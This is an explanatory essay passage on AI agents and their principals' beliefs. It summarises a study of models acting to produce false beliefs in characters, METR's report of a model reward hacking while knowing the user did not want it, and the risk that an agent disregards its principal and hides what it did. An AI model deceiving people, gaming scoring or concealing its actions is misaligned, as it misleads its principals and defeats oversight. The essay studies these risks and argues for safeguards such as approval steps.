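*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could change what others believe without talking to them. It reversed the Sally-Anne test by putting the model in Anne's position. Each task specified what certain characters should believe and where characters and objects should end up, and the model had to achieve this by moving characters and objects between rooms or changing an object's settings.

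There were 600 tasks, made up of 120 sets of goals in five settings such as a hospital and a wedding. Forty people did 15 tasks each, using a drag-and-drop version. The models also answered questions about stories in which the same goals had already been achieved. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated from the figures that Slater and colleagues report:

| Participant | Achieved all the goals by acting | Answered all the questions correctly |
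|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 54.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Three of the models were much better at answering questions about beliefs than at acting to produce them. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, and in 74 tasks it acted successfully without answering the questions correctly. A test made up only of questions could therefore underestimate what an agent can do.

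Models and people did better when all the beliefs they had to produce were true. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of those on a true-belief task. Slater and colleagues take this as a good sign for safety, though they note that the gap was much smaller for GPT-5. The gap is also one of ability, and doesn't show whether a model is willing to produce false beliefs. Producing them is harder because the model has to control what a character misses as well as what they see.

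The characters went wherever the model sent them and had no plans of their own, so the results don't show that GPT-5 could mislead a real colleague. The models were told to produce these beliefs, so the results also don't show that any of them would do so without being told. The human participants passed two practice tasks but were not experts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably more capable.

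An agent that can predict what Ana will conclude from a message can write one that corrects her mistake or one that leaves it in place, depending on what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Knowing what the principal wants and doing it

An agent can know what its principal wants and still do something else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported an example in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. A model exploited a flaw in how a task was scored and, when asked, said that this was not what the user wanted. It may have worked out the user's wishes only when asked, so the answer doesn't prove that it had them in mind while exploiting the flaw. But it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

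An agent that misreads its principal needs a different remedy from one that understands her but disregards her wishes. The first needs better evidence about her, a belief model, or a habit of asking. A better belief model won't make the second obey, and may help it hide what it did, so developers need to change what training rewards or restrict what the agent can do. One way to tell the two apart is to repeat the task after stating plainly what the principal wants and what she is mistaken about. An agent that had only misread her should then do the right thing.

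### Comparing the two kinds of harm

Agents often misread their principals. When Ruan and colleagues reviewed coding sessions with flawed instructions, the agents followed the instructions literally in nearly half of them. Most such errors waste time or produce code that someone has to fix, but some could be worse, such as deleting the only copy of a contract. Disregarding the principal's wishes may be rarer, but it could do more harm because the agent may also hide what it did.

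The payoffs from the earlier folder case can be used to roughly compare the benefit and harm of a belief model. Suppose an agent that deliberately misleads Ana does her 1,000 points of harm, and a belief model makes this slightly more likely. The table shows how large the increase can be before the belief model does more harm than good.

| Alternative to the belief-modelling agent | Prior for the contract | Gain from the belief model | Largest acceptable increase in risk per instruction |
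|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-only agent | 0.5 | 16.2 points | 1.6% |
| Agent that opens the file and tells Ana what it is | 0.9 | 1.8 points | 0.18% |
| Agent that opens the file and tells Ana what it is | 0.5 | 0.1 points | 0.01% |

The figure for harm is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on its exact size. A belief model justifies much more risk when the alternative is an agent that confidently sends the wrong file than when the alternative is an agent that tells Ana what it found. The gains also depend on Ana probably being mistaken, so they would be smaller on average across ordinary instructions.

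Only the added risk matters, and it may be very small when a language model that already knows a great deal about people uses that knowledge to interpret Ana's instructions. Developers might not be able to remove the knowledge, so they can probably reduce the risk more by limiting which files the agent can delete and which messages it can send without approval.

### Trusting an agent that has different beliefs

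So far, the question has been what the agent should know about Ana. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask what a principal has to believe about an agent before she should let it decide for her. They begin with a principal and an agent who have the same values but different beliefs. She should be willing to delegate every possible decision to the agent if, and only if, she totally trusts it:

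$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

Here *X* is any uncertain quantity, such as the payoff from sending a file, and *t* is any number. *E* is the agent's expectation, and *E_π* is the principal's. If the principal learned that the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*, she would have to expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues credit this theorem to Dorst and colleagues (2021).

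Suppose Ana is 98% sure that the contract is in folder A, and thinks the agent identifies files correctly 99.9% of the time. If the agent told her that the contract was not there, the probability she gives to folder A would fall to

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.001}{0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 0.05$$

The principal is mistaken about the folder but can still defer to the agent. If she were completely certain of her belief, no report from the agent would change her mind, so she could not totally trust an agent that might disagree.

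An overconfident agent also fails the condition. Suppose sending the right file earns 1 point, sending the wrong one loses 3, and sending nothing earns 0. An agent that is 90% sure it has the right file expects to gain 0.6 points, so it sends the file. If Ana thinks the agent is right only 60% of the time when it is this sure, she expects to lose 0.6 points and would rather it sent nothing.

Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's values differ from the principal's. To delegate every decision, she would have to agree with all the agent's preferences once she learned its beliefs and values. Delegating only one kind of decision requires less agreement, because the agent's better information can outweigh a difference in values.

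In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points. If she opens it without more information, she gains 2 points on average. Bob can learn one of the amounts that is not in the box before deciding whether to open it. If he shared her preferences, letting him decide would earn her 2.33 points on average. But he is equally likely to value opening the box 4 points more than she does or 3 points less. Letting him decide would then earn her only 1.92 points on average, so she should decide for herself.

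Bob does not need to know what Alice believes here, because she hands him the decision itself rather than an instruction he could misread. Ana could similarly write "get the contract to the client" instead of naming a folder, so her mistake about the folders would not affect her instruction. But this gives the agent more freedom than "send the file in folder A", so she has to trust its judgement and its willingness to do what she wants.
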